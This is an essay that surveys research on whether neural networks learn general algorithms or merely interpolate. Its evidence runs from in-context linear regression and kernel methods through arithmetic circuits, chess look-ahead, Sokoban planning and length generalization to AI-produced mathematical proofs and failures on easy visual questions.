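In-context learning is easiest to study on regression problems. A prompt lists inputs with their answers, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), all produced by one hidden rule, and ends with a new input x, whose answer the network has to predict. The rule changes from prompt to prompt while the weights stay fixed, so the network has to work out each rule during its forward pass, the single run from input to output.

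One attention layer can do this by taking a step of gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed. Suppose the hidden rule is linear, and start from the guess that all its coefficients are zero. One step on the mean squared error over the n examples, with learning rate η, then gives the prediction

ŷ(x) = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

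Linear attention, which is attention without the exponential and the division, computes the same sum if the queries and keys are the inputs and the values are the answers. The layer can also subtract from each answer the part that the new guess accounts for. The next layer then takes another step on the remainder.

For example, if the prompt contains (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3, then with η = 0.3 the first layer gives 0.15 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 4.5. The second layer gives 5.63 and the third gives 5.91, approaching the correct answer of 6.

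Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random problems with ten examples each. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best learning rate. Its weights, once rescaled, were so close to the hand-built ones that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the layer got worse in the same way as gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. This evidence is unusually good because it covers the weights as well as the outputs.

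More realistic networks match gradient descent less closely. Trained networks with several layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient descent steps and were better described by a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. Standard attention with a single head did not match gradient descent, though two heads came closer by cancelling each other's distortions. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes account of how the slope changes, rather than gradient descent.

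Von Oswald and colleagues call their networks mesa-optimizers, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced for trained models that themselves optimize. The label fits in that the layers reduce an error step by step. But they update a single estimate without comparing alternatives, so by the definition used here this is a learned algorithm, not learned search.

### A learned algorithm that is a kernel method

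The sum yᵢ(xᵢ · x) is also a kernel smoother with a linear kernel, except that it isn't divided by the sum of the weights. The layer therefore both takes a gradient step and averages answers by similarity. Von Oswald and colleagues consider the smoothing description too limited because it holds for only one layer, while a stack of layers keeps reducing the error. But a stack of smoothing steps can add up to a full kernel predictor.

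In the example with two points, smoothing once gives 0.62 at the input 1, where the answer is 1. If each further step smooths the remaining errors and adds the result to the coefficients, the value at 1 rises to 0.71 after two steps and 0.97 after ten, and the procedure converges to the exact fit. This is a form of Richardson iteration, a standard way to solve systems of equations. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Can Implement Preconditioned Richardson Iteration for In-Context Gaussian Kernel Regression* that ordinary transformers can approximate it, using attention for the smoothing and the other layers for the remaining arithmetic.

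They also trained 12-layer transformers on prompts with up to 40 noisy examples of a random smooth function. The best possible predictor for such functions is kernel ridge regression, a kernel predictor with a penalty that stops it from fitting the noise. After each layer, they read off the network's current prediction with a probe, a simple model trained to extract a quantity from the activations. The predictions, and the weights that the network implicitly gave to each example, moved steadily towards those of kernel ridge regression from the first layers to the last. Networks with random parameters did not show this trend, and for a different kernel the agreement was much lower and declined in the later layers.

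The final agreement is not surprising, because any network that does this task well must give nearly the same answers. The steady convergence across layers is more informative, but it does not show which method the network uses. Yan and colleagues compared the network with five iterative solvers, and its late layers resembled all five about equally.

Whichever solver the network uses, it has learned a multi-step procedure that works on functions that were not in its training data, and that procedure is a kernel method. So evidence that a transformer compares examples by similarity is not always evidence against a learned algorithm. A smaller finding supports the same conclusion for language models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Han and colleagues, who reconstructed language models' in-context predictions from attention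 weights with high accuracy and proved that such predictions approach kernel regression as the number of examples grows.

### The task-diversity threshold

In those experiments, every prompt used a new rule. Real training data contain a limited number of tasks, which a network could in principle store. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew M random linear rules, each with eight coefficients, and trained transformers on prompts that used only those rules, with fresh inputs and noise in each prompt.

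Two methods are natural benchmarks. The memorizing estimator assumes that the rule is one of the M training rules w₁ to w_M, and averages them according to how well they explain the prompt:

ŵ = Σₘ pₘwₘ / Σₘ pₘ, where pₘ = exp(−(squared error of rule m on the prompt)/2σ²)

and σ² is the variance of the noise. This has the lowest possible loss on the training rules. Ridge regression instead assumes only that coefficients are unlikely to be very large, and it is the best method for rules drawn afresh:

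ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X holds the inputs in the prompt and y their answers. With one coefficient, suppose the training rules were y = x and y = 3x, and the prompt comes from the new rule y = 2.5x. If every input is +1 or −1, σ² is 0.25 and the noise happens to be zero, the estimates are:

| Examples in the prompt | Memorizing estimator | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.35 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.46 |
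| 1,000 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

With up to about 64 training rules, the transformers behaved like the memorizing estimator and did badly on new rules. As the number of rules grew, they approached ridge regression much faster than the memorizing estimator does. The effect of further training on the same rules changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. It made the network more like the memorizing estimator below that threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

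This is close to what the compression argument predicts. The memorizing estimator has to store every rule, or 262,144 coefficients at the upper end of the threshold, while ridge regression stores none. Weight decay lowered the threshold, and giving a small network more capacity raised it. The threshold also grew only linearly, roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients per rule, although the number of rules needed to cover the space grows exponentially.

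The memorizing estimator applies the kernel reply's picture of a network to whole tasks. It blends stored rules, giving more weight to those that better match the case in hand. Raventós and colleagues also tested a blurred version of the estimator, in case the networks could not store the rules precisely. The transformers still did better on new rules than the version with the best amount of blur.

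### Why networks switch strategy

Ridge regression does not achieve a lower training loss than memorizing, so something else must explain why networks find it. The order in which solutions appear during training offers a clue. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on nested sets of rules. When the diversity of rules was intermediate, the networks first approached ridge regression and later drifted towards the memorizing estimator. In modular addition, by contrast, networks memorized first and learned the rule later.

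Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such switches by a trade-off between accuracy and description length. They model a network as a mixture of the two strategies, with

log-odds of memorizing = γN^(1−α)ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2

- N is the number of training steps.
- ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's loss is on the training tasks.
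- K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the memorizing and general strategies, estimated by running standard file compressors on their code and data.
- α, β and γ are three numbers fitted to the networks' predictions.

Early in training N is small, so the difference in length outweighs the accuracy term and the general strategy is favored. Later the accuracy term becomes larger, and the preference switches. With more tasks, K_M grows and ΔL shrinks, so the switch comes later. The delay grows more than proportionally with the ratio of the length term to γΔL. If α were 0.5, doubling that ratio would quadruple the time before the switch. The formula predicted the outputs of networks doing linear regression with an average R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit, and it did about as well in two other settings.

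Wurgaft and colleagues' result gives the compression argument's first premise the most direct quantitative support in this area, because description length appears in the formula itself. But they assume the preference for short descriptions rather than derive it. They also had to raise each length to a fitted power, which shrank as the networks got wider, so the penalty for an extra bit is not fixed. They assume a simple link between program length and what is complex for a transformer, and they call this assumption a crucial limitation. Carroll and colleagues found a similar trade-off using another measure, the local learning coefficient, which reflects how much of the weight space around a solution works about as well. This measure is closer to Wentworth's counting argument than to program length.

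In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They replaced the signal along one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the output changed. The general strategy uses an induction head, a circuit known from language models. Its first layer tags each state with the one before it, and its second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and looks up what followed. The memorizing strategy uses a different circuit, which condenses the sequence into a summary of which process it came from and then decodes that process's stored probabilities.

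Two thresholds separate the outcomes. Below the lower one, the memorizing circuit forms before the general one can. Between the two, the network generalizes for a while and then memorizes. Above the upper one, it apparently cannot store the processes reliably, and it continues to generalize indefinitely. On this account, the upper threshold reflects a storage limit, which is a kind of pressure towards short descriptions, while the lower one reflects which circuit gradient descent builds faster. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a comparable threshold for a simple model of documents on a limited number of topics. In that model too, the general solution comes first, and it lasts longer when there are more topics.

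### A fixed kernel that solves new tasks

All of these explanations take for granted that the networks have learned something a kernel predictor could not. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that on this task the assumption is wrong. They gave the problem from Raventós and colleagues to ordinary kernel machines, which treat a whole prompt as one long input and compare it with stored prompts, using a kernel that never changes. As the number of training prompts grew, the machines went through three stages:

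1. They used the average of the training rules for every prompt.
2. They inferred the rule from the examples in the prompt, and so did well on new rules.
3. They specialized to the training rules, and their error on new rules rose again.

The bias towards smooth functions that the kernel reply relies on explains this. These kernels learn low-degree polynomials first. In the second stage, the useful part of the prediction is proportional to Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x), apart from a correction for the average rule. Each term multiplies three numbers from the prompt, so its degree is three. Memorizing needs terms of degree five and above. Turnbull and Simon estimate that the cubic terms take about L²d²/2 prompts to learn, where L is the number of examples per prompt and d is the number of coefficients. This comes to roughly 8,000 for prompts like those of Raventós and colleagues.

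The cubic expression is the formula for one step of gradient descent. Smoothness thus leads a fixed kernel to the same function that a trained attention layer computes. Solving new tasks in context therefore does not prove that a model has learned features, and the outputs alone do not show whether they came from an attention layer that takes gradient steps or a kernel machine that compares prompts.

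The kernel machines do not perform as well as transformers, however. With L examples and d coefficients, the cubic part recovers on average only L/(L + d + 1) of the true coefficients, or 64% when L = 16 and d = 8, whereas the transformers of Raventós and colleagues came close to ridge regression. Turnbull and Simon also acknowledge that feature learning makes the task more efficient to learn. Their theory covers only linear rules with Gaussian inputs.

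Their theory nevertheless made a successful prediction about networks that do learn features. They trained 12-layer transformers on 256 rules, far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for random rules. In some runs they adjusted the rules to make their statistics match a Gaussian distribution more closely, through fourth order. With a full match, the network kept solving new tasks throughout training, and with a partial match, it memorized later than usual. Description length has trouble explaining this, since a list of 256 rules is about equally long in each case. On this view, variety helps mainly because a large random sample of rules has nearly Gaussian statistics.

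### How language models add

Linear regression has an exact best answer that researchers can compare with a network's output layer by layer. Language models learn arithmetic from text as one skill among thousands, and researchers have given conflicting accounts of how they add.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a model's arithmetic as a bag of heuristics. A small share of the model's neurons matter for arithmetic, and each responds to a narrow numerical pattern by raising the scores of matching answers. For instance, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05", and the paper classifies it as a detector for results that match 005 or lie between 4 and 6. The contributions of many such neurons combine, in no particular order, to give the right answer the highest score, and no single neuron determines it alone.

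*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) finds that language models use a method much closer to the algorithm that small networks learn when trained on modular addition. The models represent a number by its size and its position on several circles, with periods such as 10 and 100, and they add numbers by adding the angles. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 216 and 324 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 and represents a last digit of 5. On the circle with period 100, the angles add up to 342 degrees, which represents 95.

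In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced the same sum through the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported parallel paths. One path estimates the rough size of the result, and another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Only one number in any run of ten ends in 5, so the two paths together determine the answer. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the one.

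Part of the disagreement is about the level of description. Suppose a neuron reads the period-10 circle and fires when the cosine of the angular distance from "5" exceeds 0.9. The cosine is 1 for sums that end in 5 and 0.81 for sums that end in 4 or 6, so the neuron fires only for sums that end in 5. A researcher who catalogues neurons would list it as a heuristic, while one who looks at the whole layer would see part of a trigonometric calculation. The parallel paths also fit either description. The path for the sum's size can be described as a coarse circle or a set of range detectors, and the path for the last digit as a fine circle or a set of digit detectors.

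Researchers still disagree about whether the model computes the sum as an intermediate quantity that later steps use. If it does, rotating the period-10 angle by 36 degrees should raise the last digit by one in every problem. If the model only collects votes, no such control exists, and deleting a neuron should reduce accuracy only on problems that match its pattern. The answer could also differ between models, or between easy and hard sums in one model.

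The result is awkward for the compression argument whichever account is right. None of the three studies found the short program for addition, which is carrying digits. Adding angles is at least a general method within the range its circles cover. A bag of heuristics is somewhere between a lookup table and a rule, and Vendrov expected training to produce one when a network has limited computation for each answer.

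### Look-ahead in a chess network

Adding two numbers requires no search, but good chess moves often depend on what happens several moves later. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, combines a transformer that suggests moves with a tree search that engineers wrote. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the transformer by itself, as it chose a move in one forward pass. They used tactical puzzles with a single best line of play that are hard to judge without thinking ahead, and they found three kinds of evidence:

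- They replaced the network's activations on one square at a time. Squares where pieces would land later in the best line had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move.
- Some attention heads carried information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones.
- A simple probe could read off the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The interventions are better evidence than the probe, which might have picked up information that the network never uses. Together they are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and relies on it. That is a learned algorithm of some kind, but not necessarily search, because the network could recognize a familiar combination and recall how it continues without considering any other line.

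*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) comes closer to the stronger claim. Cruz found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and processes several possible lines, though the depth depends heavily on the position. Fully establishing search would also require finding where the network scores those lines and how the scores determine which one it chooses.

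*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles whose solution appears in the network's middle layers but not in its final answer. It repeats the tests by Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles to see whether look-ahead has failed, and concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead. A network can therefore contain an algorithm that finds the right move and still play another one, so whether its answer is right or wrong does not show whether it contains the algorithm.

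Leela is also a favourable case because its transformer learned from games in which the engineered tree search chose the moves, so training rewarded it for predicting the results of a search.

### Planning in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that had no search to imitate. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned from rewards alone, and its designers gave it neither the rules nor a planning routine.

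Bush and colleagues trained probes for concepts that a planner would need and used them to observe plans forming in an agent's activations. When they altered the plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before it moved, as one would expect of a planner but not of a set of fixed responses.

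The procedure strongly resembled a parallel search from both ends, which extends paths forward from the start and backward from the goal. With three options at every step, a ten-step search from one end covers up to 59,049 paths, while two five-step searches from opposite ends cover only 486 in total.

The Sokoban agent is the best evidence for learned search among the cases here, since the evidence covers how it builds plans, a causal test and a description of its method. It also fits what Hubinger and colleagues expected, because Sokoban levels vary endlessly and rules of thumb fail on them. The agent's network is recurrent, though, so it can run the same planning step repeatedly. Vendrov granted that recurrent networks would benefit from a reusable search routine but doubted that transformers would.

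### Graph search in transformers

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) later trained small transformers on a pure search problem: finding connections in a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with links between some of them. The training data were effectively unlimited, so a shortage of examples could not explain a failure.

Transformers trained on the right mix of graphs learned the task, and the paper shows how. The network keeps a set of reachable vertices for every vertex at the same time, and each layer enlarges a vertex's set by merging it with the sets of its members. If the sets cover everything within four links, merging them covers everything within eight, so the reach can double with each layer.

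On larger graphs, the networks had trouble learning the task. Neither adding parameters nor letting the network write out its search step by step helped. The paper concludes that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search. Although a short, general program existed and data were plentiful, training often failed to find it, much as it did with long parities.

Whether the successful networks perform a search depends on the definition. They accept any start and any goal, as Wentworth requires of a search. But they merge sets and do not rank candidates, so Vendrov might well call the method a direct computation. The method also has no learned score that could favour the wrong result.

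Reinforcement learning may succeed where training on worked examples does not. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a transformer that explores a hidden tree by acting in it, and proves that rewards can teach it to search without being told when to branch or turn back. The earlier result on graphs still stands, because that network received the whole graph as input, whereas this one uncovers the tree one action at a time. The search takes place in the agent's actions, so a developer can record it without examining the network's internals.

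## Generalization beyond the training data

A common way to test whether a model has learned a general procedure is to train it on short problems and then give it longer ones. A model that adds by carrying digits should add numbers longer than any it has seen, while one that compares each new sum with stored sums should start to fail soon after the numbers become longer than those in its training data.

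Real results are harder to interpret. The compression argument predicts a short procedure, but a short procedure can still have a limit, such as a circuit that handles at most 19 digits because no training example was longer. A model may also carry out a correct procedure with occasional slips. If every step has the same small chance of going wrong, and one wrong step spoils the answer, the share of correct answers falls with length:

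| Chance of error per step | 19 steps | 60 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 55% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.98% | 99.94% | 99% |

A procedure that makes occasional errors loses accuracy gradually. A sudden drop just past the training range suggests either a procedure with a built-in limit or a predictor that lacks similar training examples, and accuracy alone does not distinguish the two.

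### Why a fixed similarity fails on longer inputs

Suppose a kernel predictor has a separate output for each digit of a binary sum and trains on pairs of numbers with up to 19 digits each. Their sums have at most 20 digits, so the 25th digit from the right is 0 in every training example. The predictor's formula, K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y, is a weighted sum of the training answers y. Since those answers are all 0 for the 25th digit, the predictor outputs 0 for that digit on any input. The 25th digit of the sum of two random 60-digit numbers is 1 about half the time, so the predictor gets it wrong about half the time.

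The argument holds for every kernel that treats the outputs separately, so a better measure of similarity between inputs does not help. Feature learning alone does not help either, because if a network has separate output weights for the 25th digit, training will also set that output to 0.

A network can learn to add numbers longer than any in its training data by reusing the same weights for every digit. Adding one column of binary digits depends only on the two digits and the carry from the previous column, so there are eight cases, and short sums contain all of them many times. If the network applies one rule to every column, what it learns from the third column also works in the 25th, although the training data doesn't require it to use one rule.

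### Tests on longer inputs

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, but to add numbers it must also match the digits in each column, which it has been trained to do only on short numbers. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers struggle to add longer binary numbers unless the input includes explicit markers for matching digits. The paper tests looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly. They are trained on problems shorter than 20 symbols and tested on problems of 20 to 60 symbols, and an answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right.

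Training on related tasks can extend the input lengths a model handles. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained only on reverse addition, in which the digits run from right to left, had trouble with numbers longer than those in training. When the models also trained on longer examples of related tasks, they could add longer numbers, often up to the length of those examples. The longer examples may have trained parts of the network that handle later positions, which addition could then use. This would fit the account by Guo and colleagues, in which success depends on whether training has adjusted the weights that a new input uses.

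*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) found that longer training correlated with lower training loss and better length generalization in both addition and multiplication. One would expect this if the model already had a general procedure and training was making its steps more reliable.

These results, like the earlier row-filling network that Courtois and colleagues trained, show that networks can generalize to longer inputs. But *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) says that transformers still rarely generalize reliably to inputs many times longer than those in training, even with careful tuning. If training strongly favoured the shortest general program, reliable generalization should take less effort.

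### New combinations of known operations

Longer problems usually require new combinations of familiar steps. Multiplication was an early and influential test. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls people mocking the leading models for getting it wrong. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They argued that transformers match parts of a calculation to parts they saw in training instead of learning a general method. This is close to the kernel reply, but applied to parts of a problem rather than the whole.

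Models have since improved greatly by writing out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. In 2025, researchers disputed whether these steps are real reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues argued in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) that the steps imitate patterns in the training data and fail on problems that don't fit those patterns.

In one study, researchers trained language models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. The models had to apply two operations in a row to a short string of letters. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models wrote out the whole chain of steps correctly 100% of the time on combinations from the training set, but only 0.01% of the time on new combinations of the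 same two operations.

A breakdown of the errors is more informative:

| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate steps correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

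In the first row, every training example that began with a shift continued with a rotation. A model could fit the data perfectly with the rule "after a shift, rotate", without using the second instruction. If asked to shift APPLE twice, it would correctly write PPLEA but then rotate it to CCYRN instead of shifting it again to PLEAP. This matches the pattern of correct steps and wrong answers, and Zhao and colleagues also say that the models fell back on the most similar combination from training. The second row's training data has the same gap. In the last two rows, the models were trained on only one combination and apparently carried it out regardless of the instructions. They still got the right answer because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order.

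These failures are weak evidence against learned procedures. The training data contained at most three combinations, which did not distinguish the intended rule from "after a shift, rotate". Both rules are short, so the compression argument does not clearly predict which one a model would learn, and its second premise requires varied tasks in any case. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models generally learned the missing combination quickly once it made up around 0.015% of the training data.

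They support their view with a theorem that bounds the test loss:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

Here B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. Δ equals 1 when no test problem could have appeared in training, as in any test on lengths beyond the training range. The upper bound on the test loss is then 2B plus the other terms, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed B. The theorem therefore cannot show that models fail on longer problems.

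### When every step is familiar

A problem can be new as a whole even though each step in solving it is familiar. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) analyse this case in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. In one of their examples, a model has learned to translate English into French and French into German, but has never seen English paired with German. It can translate English into German by writing the French first.

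Let pᵢ be the chance that the model gets step i wrong when all the earlier steps are right. An answer can be wrong only if some step is the first to go wrong, so for a chain of T steps

P(wrong answer) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T

If an answer takes 50 steps and each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the answer is wrong at most 5% of the time, even if no training example had 50 steps.

Liang and colleagues prove a version of this for the loss that language models train on. If a model always picks the token it rates most likely and that token is wrong, it gave the right token a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss on that token is at least log 2. A low loss on single steps therefore guarantees few errors. The final loss is at most the sum of the step losses times a factor that depends on the number of tokens per step but not on the number of steps. The sum may still grow with the number of steps,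 and Liang and colleagues construct a task in which it has to, because every error reaches the final answer.

Using one predictor for all the steps also saves data. With a fixed number of examples per step, the error from limited data grows only as √T, so a chain 100 times as long makes this error ten times as large rather than 100 times.

In the experiments, models trained with written steps solved longer and new combinations of symbolic operations, while models trained without them did not learn how the operations combine. Explicitly writing down the current state of the problem was crucial. Tests on grade-school mathematics supported the same conclusions.

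The theorem requires the steps to resemble those in training and adds a penalty for any difference, which helps to reconcile it with Zhao's results. In the shift–shift test, the model's input at the second step contains a record of one shift and an instruction to shift again. No training example contained that combination, so the second step was unfamiliar. It would have been familiar if the input had contained only the current string and the next instruction, because some training examples had a shift first and others had one second.

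How a model writes its reasoning steps affects how far it generalizes. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested this by having models plan routes on maps with lakes to avoid. On two difficult kinds of unfamiliar map, models that wrote both coordinates and descriptions did substantially better than models that wrote only one of these or no steps.

Models can also learn to chain steps when developers reward only the final answer. In an experiment in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer trained on problems needing at most four steps generalized to problems needing up to 11.

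In the Sudoku experiments in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers*, the model periodically summarizes its working and continues from the summary, so each segment stays about as long as in training while the total amount of reasoning varies by orders of magnitude. The paper describes this as significantly simpler than ordinary length generalization, because the model never has to read an unusually long text.

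### New theorems

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that had no known answer. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains it in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture compares two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, both have n! terms, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 rows. A shortcut computes the determinant of a 20-row table in only a few thousand operations. The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any power of n. Both proofs have computer-checkable versions.

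They are part of a much larger wave. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed in *On mass-produced math*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so the papers cover roughly one in eleven of them. By early December, according to djbinder, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

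A model that could only blend the answers to similar stored problems would not have produced these results, because nobody had written the answers down. Most of the results also did not come from trying cases until one broke a conjecture. Only 21% of the results in the October release were counterexamples, and djbinder found a similar share among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems.

The methods are less clearly new. Aaronson's first impression was that both proofs of VP ≠ VNP rely on a difficult compression step, then finish with diagonalization, a very old technique that constructs an object different from every item on a list. One of the October papers proves a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis and, according to Leech and colleagues, describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026),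 the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two completely unrelated problems. But Zhang Jiaxin's *Two Major AI Companies Publish Proofs of "VP≠VNP" on the Same Day* (2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the work on VP ≠ VNP goes far beyond earlier techniques.

Knowing every technique used in a proof would not be enough to find the proof. Suppose mathematics had 1,000 standard techniques and a proof used ten of them in the right order. There would be 10³⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try at random. Finding the proof requires a way to choose among them, and similarity to earlier proofs can provide at most part of it.

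### What counts as far from the training data

These results are less conclusive because no one can say how far a problem is from a training set of trillions of words. The geometric definition of interpolation doesn't help, since it counts every new string of bits as extrapolation, even one that differs from a training example in only one position. Under this definition, a point lies between other points if it is a weighted average of them. No string of bits is a weighted average of other strings, because any string that differs from it in some position moves the average there away from the right value.

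A fixed kernel defines how similar a new problem is to the training data, but language models learn their own measures of similarity. Under a good enough measure, a new theorem may be close to an old one from another field. If we call a problem "near" whenever a model solves it, no result could count against the claim that models only interpolate. Testing that claim requires choosing a measure of similarity before seeing the results.

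Some tests at least make sure that a model can't copy the answer:

- **Controlled training.** Zhao and colleagues could list every combination their models had seen. The drawback is that such models are small and their data narrow.
- **Large random problems.** There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers. If every word in a training set of ten trillion words were a different sum, the set would still cover only one pair in 10²⁷.
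- **Unpublished questions.** Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose authors had solved them but not published the solutions. The team released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the answers eight days later.
- **Open problems with automatic checks.** Epoch AI collects unsolved problems for which a program can test a proposed solution.

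A problem listed as open may already have been solved in an obscure paper, so solving it does not necessarily show generalization beyond the training data. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier. An overlooked earlier solution is much less plausible for VP ≠ VNP, which specialists had worked on for decades.

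These tests show that the model had to put the answer together itself. This rules out a lookup table, but the model could still have skilfully recombined familiar parts. None of the tests shows that a problem is far from the training data in every useful sense.

### Mistakes on easy questions

The systems that prove theorems still make elementary mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and 100% when one success in several tries was enough. But they averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants.

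Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once, so these scores underestimate how well models do on easy questions in general. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of either position. A model that had learned a short, exact program for counting would not fail on a close variant. If accuracy depended mainly on distance from the training data, we would expect models to be much more reliable at counting mugs than at proving a new theorem.

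Part of the contrast comes from how people measure success. A mathematical breakthrough needs one correct proof, and failed attempts do no harm. OpenAI's model produced no reportable result on about nine out of ten of the problems it attempted. Under Kelly's strictest score, one mistake cancels all the successes, so a system can do very well on the first measure and still score badly on this one.

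Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. A model can recheck a calculation by writing it out again, but if it has misread a picture, further steps may only build on the misreading. This suggests that the models' reliability comes more from writing and checking than from what they perceive or recall in a single forward pass.

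### Local steps in a general loop

A defender of the kernel view can accept all of this and still hold that networks interpolate. A language model generates a proof one token at a time, with each forward pass taking the text so far as input. Each pass could be a comparison with training examples, while the algorithm lies in the loop that connects the passes.

A system built on a kernel predictor can handle inputs far longer than any in its training data, as binary addition shows. An ordinary predictor with a Gaussian kernel can be trained on all eight possible combinations of two digits and a carry. It fits all eight exactly, so it never has to extrapolate. If it is applied to each column from right to left, with the carry passed along each time, the system can add numbers with a million digits. It carries out the school method of addition, even though each step compares an input with stored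 examples.

The number of steps in the mathematical work makes this reading plausible. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) reports that the average result in the October release took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues put this very roughly at one to 20 million tokens, which would mean millions of passes per result if the model makes one pass per token. Most of the results, however, came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to OpenAI, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

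Checking makes such long chains workable. If a proof takes 10,000 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of a flawless proof is about 0.005%. If the system catches and corrects 99% of its errors, the chance rises to about 90%. Repeated attempts also help. If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success but a proof checker recognizes every success, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of finding a proof.

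But the rejoinder overstates the loop's role. In the addition example, a person wrote the instructions to move one column to the left and pass on the carry. A language model's basic loop contains no such instructions. It only feeds the text back in, and would do the same for a model that produced nonsense. Tools such as proof checkers add something, but whether the text becomes a proof depends mainly on which token the model selects at each step, and training determined that. Much of the procedure must therefore be in the weights, even if it takes many passes to carry out. The studies of trained transformers also found that a single pass can contain several steps of a procedure.

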